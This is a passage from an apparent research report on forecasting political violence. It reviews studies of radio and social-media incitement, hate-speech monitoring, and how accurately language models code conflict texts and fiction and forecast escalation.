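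EMBERS predicted the peak of Brazil's mass protests of June 2013 but missed their start. About 68 per cent of its alerts in that period came from its model for detecting announced protests. Unions and parties have to publish a date to draw a crowd, whereas the first protesters came out over a rise in bus fares. Fares rise in many cities without unrest, and Muthiah and colleagues conclude that the hard part is telling which events will set off widespread anger.

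They also tested what social media contributed. Using only news and other traditional sources, EMBERS had 30 per cent more lead time than with all its sources, but a third less recall. Using only social media, it lost 55 per cent of its lead time and 14 per cent of its recall. Newspapers and blogs often published organisers' plans early, while social media revealed protests that the press didn't mention beforehand.

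### Radio and the killings in Rwanda

EMBERS's score did not depend on whether a tweet only announced a protest or also persuaded people to join it. Comparing places with more and less hostile speech can't alone show whether the speech causes attacks, because local hostility tends to produce both. Researchers need something that changes who hears the speech for reasons unrelated to that hostility.

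During the Rwandan genocide of April to July 1994, in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died, the radio station RTLM called for their extermination. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this to estimate the effect of the broadcasts by comparing villages in the same commune that were at similar altitudes and distances from the transmitter, but differed in how much of their land had reception. If the position of the hills is unrelated to how villagers felt about Tutsis, any remaining difference in violence comes from the broadcasts.

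He measured participation by the number of people village courts later prosecuted. One standard deviation more RTLM coverage went with 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Reception of another station, which didn't incite genocide, made no difference. He estimates that RTLM accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total.

The effect was larger for organised militias. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 6,000 militia members to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages. Together they are 29 per cent of the 77,000 people the courts prosecuted for militia violence. The remaining 29,000 perpetrators attributed to reception are about 7 per cent of those outside the militias.

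The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier questioned RTLM's influence in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, which drew on interviews with 210 convicted perpetrators from 15 prisons. When asked whether the radio had led them to take part in attacks, 85 per cent of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most had joined after someone, often a local official or a group of violent men, recruited them in person. Convicts may have reasons to lie, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse. The two findings are also closer than they appear, since the estimate of 10 per cent is not far from the 15 per cent who said yes, and the effect on neighbouring villages would be expected if broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face.

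In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, Gordon Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. He mentions a militia member who listened on the roof of his shop and then climbed down to tell others what he had heard. But if people in villages with bad reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages by reception would tend to underestimate the broadcasts' effect. Danning also found that the statistical model predicted the violence in each village almost as well without reception. But broadcasts could add thousands of perpetrators across the country without helping to predict which villages would be worst.

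RTLM would also have been a poor source of early warning. Straus searched 34 of the station's broadcast transcripts for five signs of incitement, including calls to "defend" the nation, the word "exterminate" and *inyenzi* ("cockroach"), its name for Tutsis. Inflammatory language was more frequent and more virulent after early May, when most of the killing was over. Only four of the transcripts date from the worst weeks, so the count could be misleading.

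### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Speech can also stir up people it wasn't meant for. Serbian public radio broadcasts to Serbs, but its signal reaches some villages across the border in Croatia, where people understand the language and often tune in for the music. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) checked reception with an ordinary radio in 139 villages. Reception was unrelated to a village's distance from the border, its exposure to the war of 1991–1995 or its Serb minority.

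In the 2007 election, extreme nationalist parties won more votes in the Croatian villages that received Serbian radio, and these villages were also more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti. The team estimates that the broadcasts changed the votes of 3 to 4 per cent of the people exposed to them. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect. In an experiment, 80 Croatian students heard different mixes of recordings. Those who heard Serbian stations became more hostile to Serbs, especially if they heard the nationalist public station.

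Monitoring only what Croats say to one another could miss a source of hostility, because some of it started with a broadcast to a different audience. Votes and graffiti are not violence, though, and the study doesn't show that the radio led to any attacks.

### When Facebook goes down

Researchers have used Facebook outages to study whether the platform contributes to violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany from January 2015 to early 2017, ranging from graffiti to arson and assault. They counted the weekly posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. They also estimated what share of each municipality's population was active on that page.

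When such posts were frequent, attacks rose more in municipalities with more of these users. If two municipalities were one standard deviation apart on this measure, the gap between their attack rates was wider in a heated week than in a quiet one by 35 per cent of the average attack rate. The party's share of the vote didn't explain this pattern, which was weaker in weeks when other news, such as the Brexit vote, dominated.

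Facebook users in these towns may still have been more hostile to begin with, so Müller and Schwarz studied what happened during eight major Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. Attacks were 70 per cent lower during the internet outages and no longer rose in heated weeks.

The 70 per cent figure is probably based on very few attacks. At the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain only about two attacks, although the number would be higher if the outages affected mainly large towns. To test whether the result was due to chance, Müller and Schwarz assigned 313 outages at random 500 times. The result was weaker than the real one in 97 per cent of these trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

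In Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that the largest spike in an earlier draft's data followed the New Year's Eve assaults on women in Cologne, which could have increased both posts and attacks. Because the study compares towns within the same week, this matters only if the news from Cologne angered Facebook-heavy towns more than others, which is quite possible. Cowen also objected to using Nutella's Facebook page to measure general Facebook use, since the page had about five active users per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that no perfect measure exists. According to Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018), the statistician Dean Eckles was suspicious because all of the draft's additional checks supported its conclusion.

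Cowen's best point is that Facebook may help attackers organise, as the telephone once did, without making anyone more hateful. Outages would reduce attacks whether Facebook spreads hatred or only helps attackers organise. The peer-reviewed version of the study, Müller and Schwarz (2021), still relied on the outages.

Müller and Schwarz (2022) found a similar pattern in the United States, reporting in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* that Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims predicted more hate crimes over the following days. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, reran the analysis and confirmed that a one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use was associated with 32 per cent more anti-Muslim hate crimes. The link was weaker when they gave more weight to places with larger populations.

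### Acting on the speech

If hostile posts cause attacks, a monitor that counts them will look predictive, but a ministry that sent police wherever the count rose would achieve little. In the German figures, the average municipality had one anti-refugee incident in about 150 weeks, and a 35 per cent increase would make that one in about 110. Police would nearly always arrive in a town where nothing was about to happen, whereas reducing incitement could slightly lower the risk in thousands of towns at once.

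Since 2017, Germany's Network Enforcement Act has threatened platforms with fines if they fail to remove hateful posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful and that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The drop is small, but it suggests that hateful posts helped cause some of the crimes. If posts only reflected hostility, deleting them would remove a warning sign without reducing the danger.

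Platforms could also reduce a post's reach. In Germany in 2023, a small number of accounts spread most of the posts about migrants. ISD's *Changing tides* attributes 48 per cent of the most-shared Facebook posts about migrants to AfD politicians and 38 per cent to institutional accounts, most of which belonged to the AfD. The party and its politicians wrote about four fifths of these posts. A platform could stop recommending them without deleting them, but it would then be limiting the reach of an opposition party.

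### Dangerous speech and lists of hateful words

Most hateful speech isn't followed by violence, so monitors need a way to pick out the speech that might lead to it. The American legal scholar Susan Benesch calls speech dangerous if it can increase the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. She judges this by the message, the speaker's influence, the audience's fears, the history between the groups and the medium. An insult is more dangerous from a militia's radio station than from an anonymous account with few followers, but a word list would treat the two the same because it covers only the message.

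People who know a place can make such a list much better. The American organisation PeaceTech Lab worked with South Sudanese to compile a lexicon that explains what each term means and why it offends. In Kenya, violence after the December 2007 election killed more than a thousand people. Before the 2013 election, monitors for a project called Umati read posts in English, Swahili and several other Kenyan languages and judged how dangerous each one was. They found plenty of dangerous speech, but the election was far calmer than in 2007. Peace campaigns may have helped, and one election isn't enough to tell whether the posts were a false alarm.

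Software that only matches words makes cruder mistakes. In Myanmar, *kalar* is a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. When Facebook began to remove posts containing it in 2017, it also removed some about chickpeas and chairs, because the Burmese words for both include it. EMBERS, by contrast, missed a relevant term in Mexico, where protesters used the tag #1Dmx for a march on 1 December 2014. The software didn't recognise the tag as a date, which may be one reason it underestimated the day's protests. Writers who know that someone is looking for certain words can also avoid them.

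Less widely used languages fare worse, and so can a widely used one that gets little attention from developers. The EMBERS team switched to a new tool for reading dates that had no rules for Portuguese, so they translated the Spanish ones. The translated rules worked badly, and EMBERS underestimated the protests of March 2015, when about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of their president.

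### Planted posts and closed platforms

Anyone who knows how a monitoring system works can also try to fool it. EMBERS ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets to avoid false alerts, but one person with 20 fake accounts could get a tweet past this filter. A foreign government could use such accounts to make a rival look unstable or to draw its police to the wrong city. Automated accounts can also hide real anger. During the Mexican protests of late 2014, they flooded the movement's main hashtag, #YaMeCansé, with junk until users moved to a new one.

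Party pages are an obvious target for fake accounts, and Müller and Schwarz's measure of anti-refugee feeling depends on one such page. George Washington University's *Suspicious Election Campaign Activity on Facebook* covers nearly 220 million likes, follows, shares and comments on German parties' pages from October 2018 to May 2019. To look for fake accounts on that scale, the researchers needed data on each account's activity, not just weekly totals.

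Platforms have made such data much harder to get. EMBERS bought tweets from a reseller, Datasift, which Twitter cut off in 2015. Facebook restricted outside access to its event pages in 2018, and Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to see which posts were spreading. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to share some data with approved researchers. But their research has to be about risks within the EU, so the law is little help in forecasting violence in Venezuela or Myanmar.

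## Using language models to read and code large corpora

Project Cassandra's researchers gave up reading novels in bulk because there were too many, in too many languages. An LLM can read a novel in minutes and answer the same questions about every book. Researchers call this coding, which means assigning texts or passages to categories by written rules. Political scientists already use LLMs to code news reports, and literary scholars have begun to test how well the models interpret fiction.

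### What an LLM can follow in a story

Suppose a novel contains this (invented) passage:

> The hill people, my uncle used to say, breed like rats. He said it at every meal, and at every meal my aunt, who was born in the hills, passed him the bread.

A list of dehumanising words would flag "rats" and count the passage as hostile to the hill people. A topic model would probably classify it as being about family life. A human reader can tell that the insult is the uncle's, that he married a woman from the hills, and that the narrator is quietly making fun of him, and current LLMs usually can too.

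The passage's meaning also depends on the plot. The uncle's talk turns out to be bluster if he later hides his wife's relatives from a militia, and a warning if he joins the militia. A language model that has the whole book can connect these scenes, but word counts and topic models cannot.

With a language model, researchers can ask the same question about novels in Serbian, Albanian and French without translating them first. They can also change what they measure by rewriting the instructions, whereas older classifiers needed many hand-labelled examples for each new category.

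### From a shelf of books to a yearly score

The work starts with a rule for choosing books, such as every novel published in a country in a given year, or a random sample of them. The rule also has to specify which date to use for a reissued book. One of the Algerian books that interested the Cassandra team, Saïd Sadi's *Algérie, L'Échec Recommence*, dates from 1991, and Oltermann lists its 2015 reissue among the hints of coming change. The book is evidence of what Sadi felt in 1991 and of what a publisher thought people wanted to read in 2015.

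Books that exist only on paper need scanning. Software then turns the page images into text, and makes more mistakes when the print is poor or its developers gave the language little attention. Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, but they may overlook a passage in the middle, and a single judgment about 400 pages is hard to check. Analysts therefore often split a book into chapters, ask the model the same questions about each one and combine the answers.

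The questions come from a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to code borderline cases. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) recommend five stages. Researchers write the codebook for both people and models, check that the model can do basic tasks, measure its accuracy without further training, study its errors and, if necessary, train it on labelled examples.

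Literary categories need detailed definitions in the codebook. Wertheimer wants readers to spot tactics such as verbal dehumanisation, vague new words, reversals of truth and lies, and false regret. Nobody can code "false regret" consistently until the codebook has criteria for telling it from real regret.

The prompt should require a quotation for every judgement. The prompt in *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025), a study of reporting on Israel and Gaza, has the model record details about each victim or group of victims in an article, such as their side, whether they were civilians, and the relevant phrases. It also gives a fixed answer for articles with nothing to report. Such an option matters because a model that has to look for enemy images in every chapter will tend to find some. A simple program can then search the book for each quotation and reject the judgement if the quotation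 isn't there. This catches invented quotations, but it won't detect when the model has misread a real one.

Analysts should also repeat the coding with reworded prompts and with other models, to see which answers change. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for coding the behaviour and traits of fictional characters, supports this and lets people check the results. According to its documentation, even the best models may differ from human judgement when a trait depends on subtle cultural cues.

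The next step is to compare the model with human coders. Inter-coder agreement is the extent to which people who code the same texts independently reach the same answers. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 novels and each finds dehumanising language in 10. Both find it in 4 novels and neither finds it in 84, so they agree on 88. If each had chosen 10 novels at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor on a scale where perfect agreement gives 1.

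*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) describes a sensible procedure. Two trained people practised on 8 stories, then independently coded 64 others for the presence of 17 story elements. The researchers calculated kappa between the model and each person and reported the average. Where the human coders disagree, there is no firm standard for judging the model. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examines language that expresses approval or disapproval, and concludes that agreement was too low to rely on either human or model coders. Implied attitudes, which are common in novels, tend to be the hardest to code.

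Finally, analysts turn the codes into a figure for each country and year, such as the share of novels that portray a neighbouring people as villains. Coding errors distort this figure predictably. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of such novels but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If the true share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the measured share also rises, but only from 13.5 to 17 per cent. If the model makes more mistakes in one language than in another, comparisons between countries can be badly misleading.

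### Cassandra's "narrative strategy" as a prompt

Narrative strategy, one of Project Cassandra's nine indicators, suits this method well because the evidence for it is in the text. The illustrative prompt below uses the project's scale and, like the project, gives low scores to books with several perspectives, but the definitions of the individual scores are invented.

A language model can be instructed to read a whole novel and score how it presents the groups in conflict. A novel scores −1 if people on opposing sides each tell a substantial part of the story, and 0 if it has several perspectives but none from the opposing side. A novel with one perspective scores 1 if both sides have virtues and faults, and 2 if the opposing side has only one or two sympathetic members. A score of 3 means that one side consists of heroes and the other of villains. The scale does not apply to novels without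 conflict between groups. The model scores the narration, not the characters, so an insult does not raise the score if the story contradicts or mocks the person who utters it. The model must copy out, word for word, three passages that support its score and the passage that counts most strongly against it. It must use only the text and ignore anything it knows about the author, the book's reputation or later events.

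If all of the uncle's novel resembles the passage about the rats, it should score 1. The narrator belongs to one family, but the aunt from the hills is at least as sympathetic as her husband.

For long books, the model should take notes on each chapter, recording who narrates and how each group appears, and score the book only once it has all the notes. Averaging separate chapter scores can give the wrong result. For example, a soldier outside the walls might narrate the first half of a novel about a siege, and a woman inside might narrate the second. If each hates the other side, each half would score 3 on its own, and so would the average, but the book as a whole should get −1.

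The rule would also give the lowest score on the scale to a propaganda book in which the enemy narrates half the story and condemns himself. A codebook writer who noticed this would add that an enemy narrator counts only if the story gives him believable motives. Most codebooks improve this way, as coders run into cases the first version did not cover.

### How accurately models code reports of conflict

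Before chatbots, researchers often trained smaller models for this work. ConfliBERT, from 2022, was trained on texts about politics and violence. It sorts text into categories but doesn't converse. In *ConfliBERT*, Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues (2024) trained it further on labelled examples and compared it with general models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. On conflict texts, ConfliBERT was more accurate and hundreds of times faster. But it needs new labelled examples for a new set of categories, while a general model only needs a new codebook.

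In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better codebook helps a general model code text better. They used 1,033 short news texts, each with two marked parties, and asked what the first party had done to the second. The 15 categories include threats, protests, aid and assault, and the distinctions are subtle. For example, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who goes on hunger strike is protesting, and one who ends a hunger strike after negotiations is yielding.

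One study tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each and averaged their results. It scored each model by its mean F1 across categories, so rare categories counted as much as common ones. The models scored 0.457 when given only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when examples and rules for borderline cases were added. Telling the models to reason step by step with the full codebook lowered the score to 0.477. An earlier system, which used a decision tree that researchers had written for this task, scored 0.824.

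When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, they scored 0.893 with category names alone and 0.914 with the full codebook. A ministry that needs only this broad distinction can therefore get good results without a codebook, but narrow categories such as Wertheimer's "false regret" need a careful one.

He and colleagues then listed the same categories and definitions in reverse order. This should not have affected the models' answers, but 21.2 per cent of them changed. Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 0.625 compared with 0.619, because the changes roughly cancelled out. An analyst who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Someone who coded the novels of the 1990s with one order and those of the 2000s with the other might mistake the effect of the reordering for a change in the literature.

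In another test, He and colleagues swapped the category names, so that the definition of a protest was labeled "mobilize". The models did very badly, scoring between 0.06 and 0.19. This may be because parts of the prompt still used the old names and confused the models, not because the models ignored the definitions. Still, anyone who gives a common term such as "enemy image" a special meaning should check that the model is using that meaning.

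### Battles and massacres in Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked six models to sort descriptions of events into the six types used by the ACLED database. They took the events from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024, 1,000 from each of two countries with long-running insurgencies. Two of the models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, had received extra training on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The last column of the table shows how often each model mistook a battle between armed groups for an attack on civilians.

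| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles coded as attacks on civilians, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 10.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 4.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 0.6% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 0.3% |

Gemma and Llama mislabelled some battles as attacks on civilians but never the reverse, so their errors would make a war look more like a series of massacres. Extra training on thousands of ACLED's event summaries almost removed this problem. However, the test used other ACLED summaries written in the same house style. The adapted models would probably do worse on newspaper articles, and novels differ even more from the texts used in the extra training.

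Muki and Owolabi also report a bias towards state forces in the models' coding. In Nigeria, all six models were less likely to code an event as violence against civilians when soldiers or police were involved, by 18 to 36 percentage points. Most of this gap probably reflects real differences between the events, because the adapted models agreed with ACLED 97 per cent of the time and still showed a gap of about 31 points. The better evidence of bias is that, among events ACLED had already classed as violence against civilians, Mistral identified them as such 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were involved.

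Loaded words also changed the codes. In the Nigerian reports, inserting "unprovoked" changed the code in 21 per cent of 114 tests, compared with about 4 per cent for neutral changes of wording. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an unprovoked attack sounds less like a battle. The highest figure, 67 per cent for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six tests.

Asking a model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. On a set of clear-cut events on which the models had disagreed, Llama changed its stated reason in 97.7 per cent of cases when the wording changed. In the main Cameroon test, no type of rewording changed more than a third of its codes. Its explanations therefore varied much more than its decisions. This is another reason to ask for quotations, which a program can check.

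### The language of the question

A model may also give different answers in different languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 in Hebrew and Arabic how many people had died in particular Israeli airstrikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish how many had died in particular Turkish ones. The estimates were 34 per cent lower (± 11 points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. When asked in the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened. A simpler test of GPT-4 showed the same trend.

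Part of the cause is that the media on each side cover different deaths. But when Steinert and Kazenwadel checked the model's figures against Arabic news reports, the figures were too high in both languages. They think the model failed to match each strike to its own death toll and instead gave figures from better-known attacks.

A model coding a text has the text in front of it and doesn't need to recall a death toll, but its judgements could still depend on the language of the prompt. Swissinfo reports that ChatGPT, asked in Hebrew and Arabic about 50 randomly chosen airstrikes, also tended to describe the strikes as indiscriminate when the question was in the language of the people attacked. A researcher who codes Serbian and Albanian novels should therefore try the prompt in both languages on the same books.

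### How well models interpret fiction

Most war novels need more interpretation than news reports do. They often have a narrator who doesn't understand what he sees, such as a boy who admires the soldiers marching into his village. A reader who takes him at his word will mistake an anti-war novel for propaganda.

*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six LLMs identify unreliable narrators in 817 short English texts, about 500 of them excerpts from fiction. People with degrees in English literature agreed well on which narrators were unreliable and in what way (κ between 0.71 and 0.75). The models did much worse. Their best F1 scores, averaged across categories, were 0.64 for spotting verbal signs of doubt such as "it's hard to remember", 0.36 for noticing that another character contradicts the narrator or that the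 narrator hasn't outgrown old faults, and 0.31 for recognising types such as the naive observer or the madman.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are better. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language, logic and literature. Six of the experts who wrote the benchmark's ideal answers marked the models' responses against those answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9. Gemma 4 31B, the best model that a ministry could download and run on its own computers, scored 51.1.

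The 17 models averaged 35.1 per cent on the 40 questions of literary analysis, one of the weaker areas. That average includes two models that had not been trained to follow instructions and got almost everything wrong. The models' answers were usually relevant but left out most of the points the experts wanted. These omissions matter less for coding, where the questions are narrower than essay questions.

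Two of the failures would matter for conflict warning. One question asked how a speech by Othello shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona, although he has none at that point in the play. Models averaged 25.4 per cent on questions with misleading premises or odd wording, which were among the hardest. Someone who asks a model where a novel shows rising ethnic hatred may likewise be assuming something the text doesn't show, and may get a fluent answer anyway. For the other, Foster and colleagues rewrote Hamlet's soliloquy as a chatbot's reply and asked how this changed its meaning. All 17 models scored zero because none adequately explained the parody. This failure is relevant because satire is among the genres that Wertheimer's project tracks.

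Writers under censorship often hide their meaning. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tests subtext with a game set in an imaginary state that allows only one official narrative. One model plays a critic who must work out what an unknown author is trying to say. The critic keeps a record of the author's earlier stories, because a symbol that means nothing in one story may become clear when it returns in another. The prompt also includes a warning not to force an interpretation. Analysts could use both the record and the warning when coding real novels.

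The evidence is thinnest for languages with little digital text (low-resource languages). *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) describes cultural and linguistic weaknesses in the stories that LLMs write in Urdu, a language with far more speakers and published books than Kabyle. Reading is easier than writing, so a model might still code an Urdu novel well. But the study doesn't test how well models understand the Urdu classics, which the researchers left out of part of their comparison because they were much longer than the models' stories.

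### Nobody has tested the method against later violence

No published study appears to have used a language model to read a cultural corpus and then checked the results against later violence. The studies of fiction test whether a model reads as an expert would but do not examine war, and the conflict studies use news.

*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), by Croicu and von der Maase, comes closest to this report's topic. It uses fine-tuned LLMs to read newswire reports, and its forecasts for pairs of opponents reach up to six months ahead. These opponents are already fighting, so the forecasts don't show that a model can recognise danger in a peaceful country, let alone from its novels.

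The main obstacle now is probably the data rather than the models. A fair test would need novels in their original languages, with publication dates, from several decades and dozens of countries, most of them peaceful. Nobody seems to have assembled such a collection. Even with one, there would be few outbreaks of violence after a long peace to test on, and many of the countries concerned publish few novels.

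### Books that models know too well, and books they cannot get

A test on past wars would also be hard to interpret because models' training data includes commentary on the books. Wertheimer recommends the Bosnian novelist Ivo Andrić as a guide to the future of the Balkans. Andrić's *The Bridge on the Drina* (1945) takes place in Višegrad, where Serb forces murdered Bosniak civilians in 1992, some of them on that bridge. Critics have connected the novel with the killings ever since. A model that rates the book as ominous may be repeating those critics, and instructing it to ignore later events would not remove what it learned from them.

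One way to detect whether a model is scoring a novel's reputation instead of its text is to ask for a score from the title alone. *SAGE* (2026) compares literary judgements that depend on a work's title and reputation with judgements of the text itself. If a model gives *The Bridge on the Drina* the same risk score from the title as from the full text, reading the novel may have added nothing. A model is less likely to know the reputation of an obscure novel, but the name of a country can also mislead it. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) concerns disasters, but it also counts how often phrases such as "war in X" occur with each country's name in Dolma, a public collection of training text. A model may rate a novel that mentions Afghanistan as more threatening than the same story with an invented country.

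Many of the most useful books are unavailable to researchers, who often use out-of-copyright works when they need full texts. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), which tests whether models can find the passage that supports a critic's claim, relies on such works, and its ethics statement warns that the results may not hold outside the English-language canon. In the United States, books published since 1931 are often still under copyright. An early warning system needs this year's novels, so it would depend on publishers' permission or a legal exception. Books from small presses would be the easiest to miss.

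Translations are an unreliable way to fill the gap, because publishers choose books for translation that they expect foreign readers to like. A corpus of Algerian novels in English will contain a larger share of books by prize-winners, exiles and critics of the government than a bookshop in Algiers, and few of the cheap thrillers and patriotic romances in which hatred of a neighbour might show most plainly. Translators also have to decide how to translate slurs. If one translator writes "cockroach" for *inyenzi* and another writes "rebel", a model will code the two books very differently.

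## How well language models forecast political violence

Forecasting whether there will be another massacre next month is much harder than recognising one in a news report. Researchers have tested language models on such forecasts in three ways. Some give the model only a country and a date, so it must answer from memory. Some add figures on recent violence, and some supply current news, often by letting the model search for it. Most of the poor results come from models released before 2025 that were given little or nothing to read.

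### Memory against supplied evidence

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts that GPT-4 and Llama 2 made from memory with forecasts they made when given evidence. For each month from 2020 to 2024, the models had to forecast escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran, and estimate the number of deaths. The evidence was a summary of three months' news, two measures of its tone, and weekly death counts for the past twelve weeks.

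The best results from memory came from converting GPT-4's death estimates into one of the four labels. For Somalia, 83 per cent of these labels were right, which the researchers took as a sign of useful general knowledge. But for all five countries, the published precision and recall are exactly those of a forecaster who gives the same label every month. Somalia stayed in one category for most of the period, so repeating that category was usually right but would never have predicted a change.

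When GPT-4 chose the labels directly, giving it evidence lowered its accuracy in four of the five countries, slightly in some and clearly in others. But its average F1 across the labels rose in three countries, for example from 0.21 to 0.33 in Sudan, because it stopped repeating one label and caught some of the rarer changes.

Errors in the published tables make the size of the gain uncertain. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without evidence, although the text reports an improvement. Llama 2's scores for Israel without evidence match GPT-4's scores with evidence to four decimal places. Somebody probably copied a column into the wrong place. This matters because Israel is where evidence appears to have improved GPT-4's estimates of deaths the most.

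### "Always yes" and "always no"

Nemkova measured how unevenly the English-language press covers 22 countries and tested whether models forecasting from memory do worse where coverage is thin. Israel gets 224 times as many articles per recorded event as Myanmar. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but also nearly 267,000 events, so it falls in the middle group with 4.2 articles per event. Belarus and Poland rank among the top four countries by articles per event largely because so little violence happened there.

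The task was to predict, for each month from January 2020 to February 2026, whether violence would escalate over the next 30 days. Escalation means a rise above the recent level, so a country can remain extremely violent for years without escalating. The test set was the last 30 months for each country, a total of 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations.

The simple statistical model in Nemkova's comparison is a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It was trained on the earlier months. Its eleven inputs include total deaths, the deadliest single event, and deaths in the last fortnight compared with the fortnight before, but not the country. The table compares F1 scores for the regression, two language models released in 2024, and a rule that always predicts escalation.

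| Forecaster | All 22 countries | 7 least covered | 11 in the middle | 4 most covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, from memory | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with event counts | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
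| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, so it scored the same there as the "always yes" rule. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland and missed all five escalations. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecasting.

This describes the answers well, but the test gave the models little to rely on besides each country's reputation. The prompt contained only a country and a period, and many of the test months came after both models had been released, so nothing they had learned in training could distinguish a calm month in 2025 from a dangerous one. A well-informed person out of contact since 2023 would have had to do the same.

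GPT-4o's score of zero also looks worse than it is. Belarus and Poland had no escalations, so "no" was the right answer in 115 of the 120 cases. With only five escalations in this group, one or two different answers would have changed the score a lot.

Nemkova suspects that unequal press coverage in the training data causes these patterns, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The results for individual countries fit a simpler explanation, which is that Llama predicts escalation for countries with a reputation for violence. It also predicted escalation in every test month for Israel, the most heavily covered country of all, and for Ukraine, Sudan, Mali and Haiti.

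### Why event counts made the forecasts worse

Nemkova then gave both models ACLED's event counts for three recent months. Scores fell in the least covered and middle groups and rose only in the most covered group, where they had been close to zero.

Llama's F1 score fell partly because of how F1 is calculated. In the least covered countries, Llama no longer answered "yes" every time, so its recall dropped from 1 to 0.40, but its warnings became slightly more reliable, with precision rising from 0.25 to 0.30. GPT-4o did get worse in these countries. Its precision fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while choosing months at random would have given 0.25.

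Nemkova's explanation is that the models lack the context to interpret event counts in each country. Two hundred events in three months are a very different sign in Myanmar, where fighting is constant, than in South Sudan, where it comes in bursts. But the models' evidence was also poor, because it counted events, although the question was about deaths, and left out the most recent weeks, which the regression's data included. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a language model would do worse than a regression given the same data. Even so, the evidence helped in Myanmar, where GPT-4o caught all three escalations with only two false alarms.

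In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, a follow-up with much better evidence, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama 3.3 sixty days of conflict statistics, economic and social indicators, news topics and the forecasts of two machine learning models. Deaths escalated within two weeks in 65 of the 310 test cases, which came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Llama's single answers had an F1 score of 0.278, lower than the 0.347 that always predicting escalation would have scored.

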